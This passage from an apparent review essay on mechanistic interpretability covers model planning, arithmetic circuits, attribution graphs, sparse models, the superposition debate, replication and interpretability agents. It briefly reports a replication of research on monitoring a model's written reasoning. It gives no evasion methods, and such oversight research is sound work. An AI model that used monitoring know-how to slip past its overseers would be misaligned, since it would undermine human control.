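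Several groups have since looked for the same mechanism in models that anyone can download. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They counted a feature as planning only if it pointed to a later word and if suppressing it early both removed that word and changed the words leading up to it. No feature met these criteria. The features that promoted "habit" mattered only at the last step, where cues from the sound and from the phrase "had to grab" combined.

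The same model did plan when writing some programs. In one task, it had to sort a list by the second item in each entry, which has index 1 in Python. A feature for "1" was already active when the model wrote the comma several tokens earlier. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) distinguishes two conditions. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to write a context that leads up to the word. Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, first on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must choose "an" to fit the coming word "accountant".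 Only the largest model reliably chose "an" when it was correct. Suppressing the features for the planned noun made "an" less likely, so the model met both conditions on this task, though it planned only one word ahead.

On couplets, the result was mostly negative. Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those for another sound, and the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Without any intervention, they rhymed correctly only about 60% of the time. To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the altered line and from the original one, and had the model finish both while still steering it towards the new rhyme. If the model had written the altered line towards that rhyme, that line should have been easier to finish with it, but the model did equally well on both. Ameisen also helped lead the Haiku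 studies, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the difference.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested larger models from three families. In the largest model of each family, a simple classifier could predict a couplet's coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. They then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this made the model use the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost no effect, even though the activations predicted the rhyme, because these models still took the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

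Ma and Rui traced the effect in Gemma to five attention heads that carry the rhyme from the last word to the line break. They used only five pairs of prompts, and the 95% confidence interval for the 63% runs from 48% to 78%, but the difference between Gemma and the other two models is much larger than that uncertainty. Their test also shows less than the Haiku study did, because a model could pass a rhyming sound through the line break without having chosen a word, let alone written towards it.

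Some of the remaining disagreement comes from differing definitions of planning. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It tests for forward planning by looking for representations of the target rhyme family at the end of the first line, which could include the last word as well as the line break. The original claim still stands for Haiku, but it does not extend to every model that can rhyme, because in the later tests a model with 70 billion parameters did not plan in the same place and the same way.

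### Adding 36 and 59

Addition allows a more thorough check, because researchers can run a model on every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see when each feature is active. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Haiku answers 36 + 59. In one low-precision path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. In another path, which handles only last digits, a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activates one for sums that end in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

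The two paths were largely separate. Suppressing the low-precision features did not affect the last-digit path. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, Haiku confidently answered 98, which has the correct tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. The pattern did not hold when they suppressed the 9, which gave 91 rather than the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. The researchers warn against reading too much into such numbers.

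They call a feature for a particular pair of digits a "lookup table" feature, and simple arithmetic explains why something like it has to exist. Before its threshold, a feature that reads two inputs computes a sum, $f(x,y) = g(x) + h(y)$, so

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4).$$

If the feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so the feature must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. It can't detect "sums to 5" in one step. The model first needs intermediate features that respond to particular combinations.

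Haiku also uses the same lookup feature to predict publication years in academic references. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36, where 1959 is the year before the journal's first volume. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is stronger support than another sum would have been, because nothing in the reference looks like an addition problem.

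When asked how it got 95, Haiku described a different method, in which it added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as schoolchildren learn to do.

The researchers also found that they had been mislabelling features. When they had only examples of ordinary text, they thought the feature for 6 + 9 meant "the sum ends in 5", and they didn't see the mistake until they checked the complete set of sums. Most features in other graphs, such as those for refusing a request, have no complete set of inputs to check against, so their labels probably contain similar mistakes that nobody has noticed.

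### Do the accounts of addition conflict?

Two other groups have explained how language models add, and their descriptions seem quite different. Nikankin and others studied individual neurons and found what they called a "bag of heuristics". Each neuron implements a rough rule, such as promoting answers in a certain range or with a certain remainder, and the right answer is the one that most of the rules promote. Ameisen and colleagues found features that fit this description well.

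Kantamneni and Tegmark first found that models represent numbers along a helix, which combines a number's size with its place on circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. They then proposed that models add by rotation, using a version of the Clock algorithm found in small networks that do modular addition. Keeping only the helix's dimensions preserved much of the models' performance.

| Account | What researchers examined | How the last digit comes about |
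|---|---|---|
| Bag of heuristics | Neurons | Many rough rules add up |
| Helix | Representations of numbers | Rotation around circles |
| Attribution graph | Transcoder features | A table of digit pairs |

All three agree that a model works out the size of the answer and its remainders in parallel. They differ on whether it uses a rotation or a table. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations discuss this difference in a joint review whose opening section is by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. They point out that training rewards a transcoder for preserving information but not geometry, so the transcoder can "shatter" a helix into separate features that look like entries in a table. An attribution graph also covers only one prompt, so it shows how the model computed 36 + 59 and is only indirect evidence of how the model adds in general.

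The table may therefore be partly a product of the tool. The helix is also incomplete, because Haiku has important features, such as one for numbers that start with 95, that don't correspond to any wave. Ameisen and colleagues also note that some of their features resemble neurons that Kantamneni and Tegmark described as sums of waves with a threshold. If so, the same component can count as an entry in a table or as part of a rotation. The accounts conflict only if someone claims that one of them is the whole algorithm. As with the clocks, pizzas and cosets, the accounts agree on the right answers, so a better test would be which one predicts the model's mistakes.

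In October 2025, Anthropic researchers published a study that used features and geometry together to examine another counting task. In fixed-width text, a line breaks before any word that would run past the edge. To predict a break, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to infer the width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current one, and compare the space left with the length of the next word. If lines are 50 characters wide and the current one has 44, six characters remain. A space and "rabbit" need seven, so the line should break.

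The model represents the character count as a position along a curve in a few dimensions. Individual features each cover a stretch of this curve, so a list of features would not have shown its shape. Certain attention heads rotate the curve for the count relative to the curve for the line width, so that the two line up when the edge is near. Later layers represent the space left and the length of the next word in perpendicular directions, so a straight boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. The researchers confirmed the account with interventions and found strings of characters that make the model miscount. This account explains more than the graph for 36 + 59 because it covers a computation across many texts and includes the part that attention plays in it.

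### What a quarter of prompts can show

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that the published examples are successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

Selecting cases this way does little to weaken a claim that a mechanism exists. If suppressing "rabbit" at the line break changes the end of the line, that result holds even if the method fails on another prompt. The researchers also chose their groups of features before measuring the effects of interventions, and tried to run follow-up experiments only after settling on a case. This makes it less likely that they picked cases because the tests had gone well.

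Case studies alone do not establish how common a mechanism is. Even if a mechanism appeared in every successful graph, its frequency among the prompts tried could be anywhere from 25% to 100%, because nobody knows whether the model used it on the prompts without successful graphs. The prompts tried were also not a random sample of what people ask Haiku.

The failures also follow a pattern, because attribution graphs take attention as given. They show what information moved but not why. For the sentence about Aunt Sally, the graph shows only that Haiku wrote "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, and omits the induction mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues found the same problem with multiple-choice questions. When Haiku had to pick the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" back to the "B" in the list without explaining how the model identified that option as correct.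 Two years earlier, Lieberum and colleagues had partly explained this behaviour in Chinchilla, and attribution graphs alone revealed less about it than their work did.

Tracing fails on other prompts because of the error terms. Haiku refused a request for malware with scrambled spelling, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the origin of the refusal could not be traced. Graphs also leave out inactive features, although a feature can matter because something has switched it off. For example, familiar names suppress Haiku's features for being unable to answer.

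The published cases therefore under-represent behaviour that depends on where a model attends, on unusual text, or on suppression. Lindsey and colleagues observe that almost every prompt involves several mechanisms working in parallel. This may well be true, but the evidence comes from the kinds of prompt that their tool can handle. They conclude from these limits that if a search with attribution graphs found nothing dangerous in a model, that would be only slight evidence that the model was safe.

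Other groups have rebuilt the method for small open models and reproduced many of the findings. By the time of the joint review, people had made more than 7,000 graphs on the public site Neuronpedia. In many of those cases too, error terms blocked the important paths. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns by the features that interact to produce them.

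### Models trained to have simple circuits

Another approach is to train a model whose circuits are easier to read. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes language models similar to GPT-2 in which nearly all the weights are zero. After each training step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the others to zero. Each neuron then has a few dozen connections instead of thousands, which makes it harder for the model to spread a computation over many components.

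One circuit decides how to close a piece of quoted text in Python, where a string that opens with a single quotation mark has to end with one, and likewise for double marks. It works in four steps:

1. The model records single marks in one channel of the residual stream (one entry of the vector) and double marks in another.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer turn these into a signal that there is a quotation mark and a signal for which type it is.
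3. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second signal from there.
4. The copied signal determines which closing mark the model predicts.

The whole circuit uses five channels of the residual stream, two neurons, and one channel each for matching and copying in the attention head. It still does the task when researchers remove the rest of the model, and the model fails when they delete the circuit's few connections. OpenAI's circuits for harder tasks, such as tracking a variable's type, are less clear and only partially explained.

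To compare models, the researchers wrote a set of simple tasks and cut each model down to the smallest circuit that could still perform them to a fixed standard. Circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models of similar general ability. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Increasing the model's size improves this trade-off.

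*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by a member of the project, compares these circuits with the one for indirect object identification, whose 26 attention heads have 64 channels each. The new circuits need about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviour of "roughly similar complexity". The comparison depends heavily on that similarity, but remembering one of two quotation marks seems easier than working out which of two names to repeat.

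The sparse circuits did pass a stricter test of faithfulness than the one in the earlier study. The test replaced everything outside each circuit with its average value over general training text, while the earlier study used averages over sentences much like the test sentences. Averages over similar sentences preserve some information about the task, so a circuit has to produce more of the behaviour itself when the averages come from general text.

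The main objection is that these are new models that nobody uses. A circuit in a sparse model shows that a transformer can learn to solve a task this way, but not that GPT-2 or Claude does, just as the hand-built curve detector could not by itself show how InceptionV1 detects curves. The essay says in a footnote that this makes the comparison harder, but predicts that researchers can extend the technique to existing models. One idea is to train "bridges" that translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of an existing one on a narrow range of text. The sparse model would then stand in for the existing one, and researchers would have to check it against the original by intervention, as they do with attribution graphs.

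## What happens to a theory that rests on very few cases?

Around the start of 2023, Neel Nanda knew of "maybe three" well-understood circuits in language models and wanted at least 20. The recently published indirect-object circuit had revealed things nobody had set out to find, such as heads that take over when others fail. Nanda hoped that more cases would reveal other general principles. They could also show whether different models solve a task with the same circuit, and provide known answers for testing faster methods. Each case can also make the next one easier. Nanda thought the indirect-object circuit would have been much harder to decipher without the earlier work on induction heads.

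Nobody seems to have published a comparable count since, and a new one would depend on how much checking a circuit needs to be included. In 2024, Shi and colleagues examined four circuits from trained models, and none passed all three of their tests. People have made thousands of attribution graphs, but each is only a hypothesis until someone tests it on the original model.

### What three cases can establish

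Suppose a researcher picks $n$ circuits at random and finds backup heads in all of them. If a share $p$ of all circuits have backup heads, the chance of this result is $p^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% lower bound on how common backup heads are:

$$p_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Circuits studied | Lower bound if all of them show the pattern | Chance of meeting an exception if 10% of circuits are exceptions |
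|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 3 | 37% | 27% |
| 20 | 86% | 88% |

If three circuits all show a pattern, most circuits could still lack it. Finding it in all of twenty circuits would rule that out, provided the researchers had picked the circuits at random and interpreted each one correctly.

Researchers don't pick circuits at random. Nanda advised newcomers to look for a task that a simple algorithm could solve, where the model produces a single token and there are two natural answers to compare, such as "Mary" and "John". Nanda also recommended choosing a task that is common in the training data and the smallest model that can do it. This is sensible advice for finishing a study, but it favours tidy circuits. It also favours circuits made mostly of attention heads, because researchers find MLP layers harder to decipher. Publication adds a second round of selection, since researchers mostly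 publish the cases they managed to explain.

Adding more cases doesn't correct a bias toward publishing tidy circuits. If half of all circuits are tidy, and a tidy one is nine times as likely to be published, then about 90% of published circuits will be tidy, whether there are 20 of them or 2,000. A larger collection would still help refute general claims, because an exception counts against a claim however researchers found it.

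### The car among the dogs

Superposition, probably the field's most influential theory, entered the field through a single circuit. In 2019, Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata traced the output of InceptionV1's car neuron into the next layer and found the signal spread over neurons that mainly detect dogs. "Zoom In" proposed that the network had stored the car in a combination of neurons already used for something else, which saved it a neuron. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same part of a picture, so the network would seldom confuse them, and a later layer could recover the car from the combination.

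Two neurons can store three features in this way if the features' directions are 120° apart. A later layer reads a feature by measuring how far the neurons' activations point in its direction. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU turns the negative readings into zero, so the network recovers all three values exactly. If the first two features are both active with strength 1, each reads ½ instead of 1. This kind of storage therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

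Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes small networks trained to compress artificial features through a narrow layer and then recover them. The networks often learned to represent more features than they had neurons. In *Superposition memorization and double descent*, Anthropic cautioned that these experiments had covered only networks trained on unlimited data, which the networks could not fit completely.

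The toy models showed that training can produce superposition, but not that it had done so in InceptionV1 or in a language model, where the main evidence was the large number of polysemantic neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, suppose that two features have perpendicular directions, and that one makes two neurons positive while the other makes the first neuron positive and the second negative. Both neurons respond to both features, but there are only as many features as neurons, and the features don't interfere with each other.

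The theory nevertheless shaped much of the research that followed. If networks combine unrelated features, researchers have to separate them before they can interpret the network. Sparse autoencoders were meant to do this. In 2023, Anthropic researchers tried them on a one-layer language model. A rater gave the model's median neuron 0 out of 14 for interpretability, while the autoencoder's features scored far higher.

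Readable features are only indirect evidence that the network itself packed them together. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which autoencoders found plausible features in networks with random, untrained weights. It also cites work in which autoencoders that started from different random weights learned different features from the same model.

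Theorists worked out how a network might compute with overlapping features. In one construction, a single layer of roughly $m^{2/3}$ neurons computes whether both features are present for each of the about $m^2/2$ pairs among $m$ features. Evidence that trained networks do anything similar was scarce. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, noted that little work had investigated whether networks can learn such circuits in practice. *Computation in superposition two handcrafted models* also notes that there were few concrete examples, and starts with a network built by hand.

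Superposition should also leave traces in the weights. When components share a narrow channel, some will affect others by accident, through useless or harmful connections called interference weights. In August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson wrote in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that no one had yet been able to point to specific examples in a trained transformer. They trained a one-layer transformer to find some.

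### One of the finders withdraws the reading

Cammarata now thinks that he and Olah misread the car circuit. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, attributes the circuit's connections to ordinary generalisation and composition. He argues that if the network were storing the car in the dog neurons, some later neuron would have to combine them in the right proportions to recover it, and he reports that none does. The car circuit was the only one of its kind that he ever saw and, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second.

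The missing readout matters more here than the missing second case. Storing the car is useful only if something retrieves it, so the original explanation implied a prediction about the next set of weights. Interpreting a second circuit in the same way, without checking that prediction, could easily have repeated the mistake. Even when a single case is sound, its lower bound is only 5%.

Cammarata also rejects the best-known example of a polysemantic neuron, which responds to both cats and cars. He now thinks it detects a V shape that cats and cars share. "Zoom In" had argued against a shared property because of the images generated to excite the neuron. Researchers could test the new account directly with drawings of plain V shapes, much as they tested the curve detectors with drawn curves.

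Cammarata's main alternative to superposition is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new meanings from those it already has. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that it had two unrelated meanings. If Cammarata is right, each meaning is related to an earlier one, whereas under superposition the features that share a neuron can be an arbitrary mixture, so knowing one barely helps to predict the others.

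This account is easy to apply too broadly, because a determined reader can find a chain of associations between almost any two things. Records from training are a better test, since they show whether the intermediate meanings came first. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1's original architecture, which still produced messy late layers, and followed the least readable neurons he could find through training. He reports that they expanded to respond to related things in a way that made sense.

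He also trained versions with later architectural improvements, keeping the model size and training data the same. In the original network, almost no neurons in the last layer were interpretable. In the improved versions, 99% to 100% were. Since the original architecture was still hard to interpret when retrained, better tools for looking at neurons can't explain the whole difference.

Another of his experiments tests superposition more directly. If networks represent unrelated features with the same neurons when they have too few, smaller networks should be harder to read. Cammarata trained the improved design across a 300-fold range of sizes and found it broadly readable at every size. Smaller networks had coarser categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, where larger networks had several neurons for specific kinds. This is better evidence than the reinterpretation of one old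 circuit, because the two explanations predict different results. But an image classifier has far fewer things to represent than a language model, and "readable" is partly a matter of judgement.

### Are the neurons of language models readable?

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. (A neuron's positive and negative activations count as separate poles.) About 7% have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues don't yet understand 2% to 4%. These figures come from what he calls preliminary audits.

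Cammarata's percentages are much higher than those of 2023. The median score in the one-layer model was 0, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Since then, the models, the tools and the idea of what counts as one job have all changed. Cammarata says that his percentages depend on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. He also found that tools can make a neuron look polysemantic when it isn't. For example, one neuron responds to text about the Titanic, and many of its apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the preceding text.

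In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. When the researchers removed the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%, so its performance depends mostly on the strongest activations.

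Next, the researchers asked how many functions a neuron has. They traced which earlier components drove each strong activation and which later ones used it, then grouped activations with similar circuits into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

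They also tested short descriptions of the neurons written by AI agents. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, because a description that captured only the general topic would often pass. Using a description to simulate the neuron's strong activations is harder, because the simulation has to get them right token by token. It repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

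Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons write as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the model has to name the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it has to name the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's inputs suggest two unrelated functions, but its output is the same in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Earlier in 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues had found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do.

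### The critics

Many researchers were unconvinced by Cammarata's essay, according to Newsroom America's (2026) summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it did not make the underlying problems any easier. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far, and said it was still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

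Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because identifying what a neuron does falls far short of explaining how neurons together produce an answer. Hilton's centre found exact or nearly exact rules for several neurons in its 432-parameter network but could not explain the network's accuracy.

The most detailed reply so far concerns the sparsity result. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep on each token. In all four families of dense models, which run every neuron on every token, the share of neurons kept fell as models grew, for example from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But the number kept rose, because larger models have so many more neurons.

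| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion parameters | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

According to the reply, the Goodfire figure also left out an expert that runs on every token. Including that expert raises the share of active neurons the model keeps under Goodfire's rule from 7.8% to about 18%. A more efficient rule, which ranks all the neurons together, needs 12%.

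Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, nobody could read 286,000 of them for a single token, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to read everything a model does. A circuit for one behaviour may need far fewer. The reply measures how many neurons a model uses, but it gives little evidence about whether each has a single meaning. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% claim.

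### What is left of superposition?

If Cammarata is right, the car circuit is no longer evidence for superposition. But the superposition hypothesis covers more than this circuit, and parts of it have other support. The toy models still show that training can produce superposition. The recent work on neurons mostly concerns MLP layers, whereas a transformer may need superposition more in its residual stream.

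Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, which has much more need for compression, but not in the MLP neurons. Having it everywhere would cause too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved.

The stream in GPT-2 small is crowded because 36,864 neurons (12 layers of 3,072) write to only 768 dimensions. At most 768 directions can be mutually perpendicular, so the neurons' outputs must overlap even if each neuron has exactly one meaning. Some of this overlap is harmless, since many neurons write related things. But it also means that the connections between neurons may be hard to interpret even if the neurons themselves are easy to interpret. Turner and colleagues likewise argue that even a perfect set of features would have to pass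 through the stream, where interference could create apparent connections that the model never uses.

Evidence that neurons are a poor unit for explaining a network isn't always evidence for superposition, in which a network has more features than neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that principal components describe AlexNet, an early image network, better than neurons do. Principal components are perpendicular directions, so there can't be more of them than there are neurons. AlexNet seems to spread its representations over many neurons, but this result doesn't require it to have more features than neurons.

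The hypothesis also assumes that features are directions. If directions always stood for features, changing a vector's length should change only how strongly a feature is present. But Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steered the model towards one task but, when added together, steered it towards an unrelated one. Hewitt trained these vectors to have such effects, so the results show how a model can respond to unusual activations, but are weaker evidence about the features it uses on ordinary text.

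Superposition therefore remains plausible for the residual stream but is now more doubtful as a general explanation of messy neurons. This weakens the justification for sparse autoencoders, at least on MLP layers, although attribution graphs based on similar tools have passed intervention tests that don't depend on the theory. Cammarata's conclusions warrant the same caution, because much of the evidence comes from one company and the audits of language models are preliminary.

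### One model at one moment

A circuit that researchers have interpreted correctly might still exist in only one network. Biderman and colleagues observe that most circuit analysis covers a single model, and often a single training checkpoint. When someone finds a circuit in GPT-2 small, they typically don't know whether it also exists in GPT-2 medium, in a copy trained from different random weights, or halfway through training.

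Biderman and colleagues cite several studies that compared mechanisms across models. In 2024, Tigges and others followed circuits across checkpoints and model sizes and found that the high-level mechanisms were consistent, but the components that carried them out changed considerably. Rivière and Trott found in 2025 that the attention heads most responsible for distinguishing the senses of a word sat in different layers depending on the random initialization. Biderman and colleagues conclude that "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" is the wrong level of description for a scientific theory, which should describe what stays the same from one network to another.

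This fits the weak form of universality, in which networks share algorithms but not their exact implementation. Even the weak form has exceptions. In modular addition, changing the attention mechanism was enough to switch a network from the Clock algorithm to the Pizza algorithm. Biderman and colleagues also cite several studies in which high-level mechanisms varied widely, and the models' behaviour on edge cases varied with them. These differences may be what matters most for predicting how a model will act in unusual situations.

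Retraining a network from new random weights solves part of the sampling problem, because the retrained networks are a random sample of what that training procedure produces. Wu and colleagues found that their $\rho$-set account held for 55 of 100 networks trained on $S_5$, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 45% to 65% for all such networks. Hand-picked circuits can't provide that kind of estimate. But the estimate applies to only one task and one network design, so retraining can't replace the study of different circuits.

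Biderman and colleagues also object that most mechanistic interpretability describes what a finished model computes without investigating why training produced that computation. They say this misled people about neurons in image networks that respond to only one class of picture. These neurons looked like promising units for interpretation, but researchers later found that they damaged the networks' performance, and then that they were leftovers from early training.

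They would count it as progress towards a real theory if researchers could predict a property before training finishes, then change it during training, and eventually design training to produce it. By this standard, research on induction heads is well ahead of research on other circuits. Aoyama and colleagues can predict roughly when induction heads will form, and other researchers have suppressed or promoted them through the training data. In 2024, Chen and others changed when a language model developed an internal representation of syntax, and confirmed that an improvement in the model's grammar depended on that representation.

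Such experiments require many training runs, or at least saved checkpoints. This is practical for small models, but nobody is likely to train a frontier model a hundred times to see how often a circuit appears, so researchers will have to infer that from smaller models.

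## Who checks case studies, and can AI agents produce more of them?

Most corrections to explanations of the circuits for modular addition, group multiplication and identifying indirect objects came from researchers who also had a new result to publish. Few people recheck an explanation just to see whether it is correct. AI agents (language models that can run code and act on the results) have begun to explain circuits and neurons, and could produce many more claims that need checking.

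### Why so few researchers recheck published work

A LessWrong user, zroe1, estimates that a junior researcher needs 10 to 25 hours to find out how solid an AI safety paper is. zroe1 and colleagues had trouble replicating several well-received papers, and concluded that one was mostly false and that its good statistics depended on a very specific evaluation setup. zroe1 did not name the paper, so nobody else can check that conclusion. The complaint was also about AI safety research in general.

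Checking also brings little reward. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that researchers under pressure to publish new work gain little prestige from "cleaning work", especially when they check only a small part of a paper. Money may be less of an obstacle. zroe1 thought a small team could check most of the important safety papers for about $200,000 a year, and one commenter said they would probably give such an organisation at least $100,000.

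When people do check something, they often share the result in a Twitter thread, a Discord server, a forum comment or a private message. Lan and colleagues point out that newcomers rarely find these discussions and that some may disappear.

### A proposal for continuous review

Lan and colleagues open with the dispute over group multiplication, in which two peer-reviewed papers gave conflicting accounts and a third found both partly right. They propose a website where researchers would post replications, negative results, partial results and criticism, and where others could comment or revise at any time. The site would record who contributed what, so reviewers could build a public portfolio, much as programmers do on GitHub.

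Users would also propose guidelines and debate them using evidence from experiments on the site. For example, a guideline might require researchers to confirm that a method fails on a random model, or to use several kinds of corrupted prompt in activation patching. Lan and colleagues want these rules to be minimal and open to revision. One precedent they cite is MIAME, a biology standard for what reports of gene-expression experiments must contain.

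The last part of the plan is to track what each claim depends on, down to individual plots and assumptions. If someone refuted an assumption, software would mark the claims that relied on it as doubtful and alert the people following those claims. For example, when Cammarata withdrew his reading of the car circuit, such a record could have shown which later work relied on that reading. Recording how much the work relied on it would have been harder, because superposition also had support from toy models.

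Lan and colleagues expect some people to object that practical results are enough, and that a method for steering a model works if it steers well. They reply that someone still has to define "steering well", and that a benchmark may not represent the situations where people will use the method. Others may fear that standards would restrict research. Lan and colleagues answer that the rules should cover only the essentials and that the community should drop any that prove arbitrary.

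The plan deals best with the problem of scattered findings. It does less about the shortage of time, because the site would depend on volunteers, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no active users yet. A portfolio of reviews will help a career only if employers come to value it.

### What recent checks have found

Second Look Research, a group that replicates AI safety papers, ran a fellowship to do this in summer 2026. It found that Google's results on monitoring a model's written reasoning still hold for GPT-5.5, which is more capable than the models Google tested. The group expects that once it has replicated a paper, testing a new model will usually cost at most about $5,000. Writing up the results has sometimes taken longer than the engineering. However, the Google results concern how models behave rather than a circuit inside them.

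*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* describes an attempt to replicate Jack Lindsey's finding at Anthropic that Claude models can sometimes report on their own internal states. Llama did not show the effect. The post concludes that this kind of introspection is not a general property of large models trained as assistants, and suggests that something in Anthropic's training may produce it. But it also cites work that used a more sensitive measure and found weaker signs of introspection in other open models, so the models may differ only in degree.

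An unsigned audit, *Case Studies*, graded 13 published claims by the strength of their evidence. It gave the top grade, "validated", to superposition and the algorithm for modular addition, but only within small artificial networks. Induction heads ranked next. It graded seven claims "causally suggestive", including the indirect-object circuit and copy suppression, and three "proposed", including the claim that sparse autoencoder features are units of computation. Researchers had often shown that a behaviour needs a circuit, but not that the circuit is enough to produce it.

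The top grade for modular addition seems generous. According to the audit, researchers have explained every weight matrix, but Nanda and colleagues left open how the neurons multiply, and later teams found other algorithms in similar networks. Grading published evidence is much quicker than repeating experiments, but it can't reveal a mistake that nobody has looked for.

### How an agent explains a component

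Automated tools such as ACDC can find the components of a circuit, but people have usually had to work out what each one does. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built an agent called HyVE for this step. In one of their test models, which computes the share of tokens so far that are "x", the agent explained an MLP in the first layer as follows:

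1. It wrote code to inspect the MLP's activations, and observed that the output differed in size between "x" and other tokens.
2. It proposed that the MLP detects whether the current token is "x".
3. To test this, it planned to copy activations from "x" positions to other positions and the reverse. If the description was right, the model should count the wrong tokens.
4. It ran the experiment, and the model's outputs changed as predicted. Had they not, the agent would have recorded the failed hypothesis and tried another, up to a limit of three.

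After examining every component, the agent assigns each one to a general type, briefly describes its role, and states what the whole circuit does.

The agents that wrote descriptions of single neurons for Tigges and colleagues also ran experiments. Besides running the recognition and simulation tests, the researchers used the descriptions to write new text, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

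Like the generated images in the curve-detector study, such text shows that a description has captured something that strongly excites the neuron, but not what the neuron does at moderate activation levels. That matters less here than for the curve detectors, because Tigges and colleagues had found that the model depends mostly on strong activations.

A description of what activates a neuron can leave out what the neuron does. Shone and Dunlap note that the automated description of their "John" neuron doesn't mention John, the word the neuron adds to the output. A test that only checks which passages activate the neuron would not reveal the omission.

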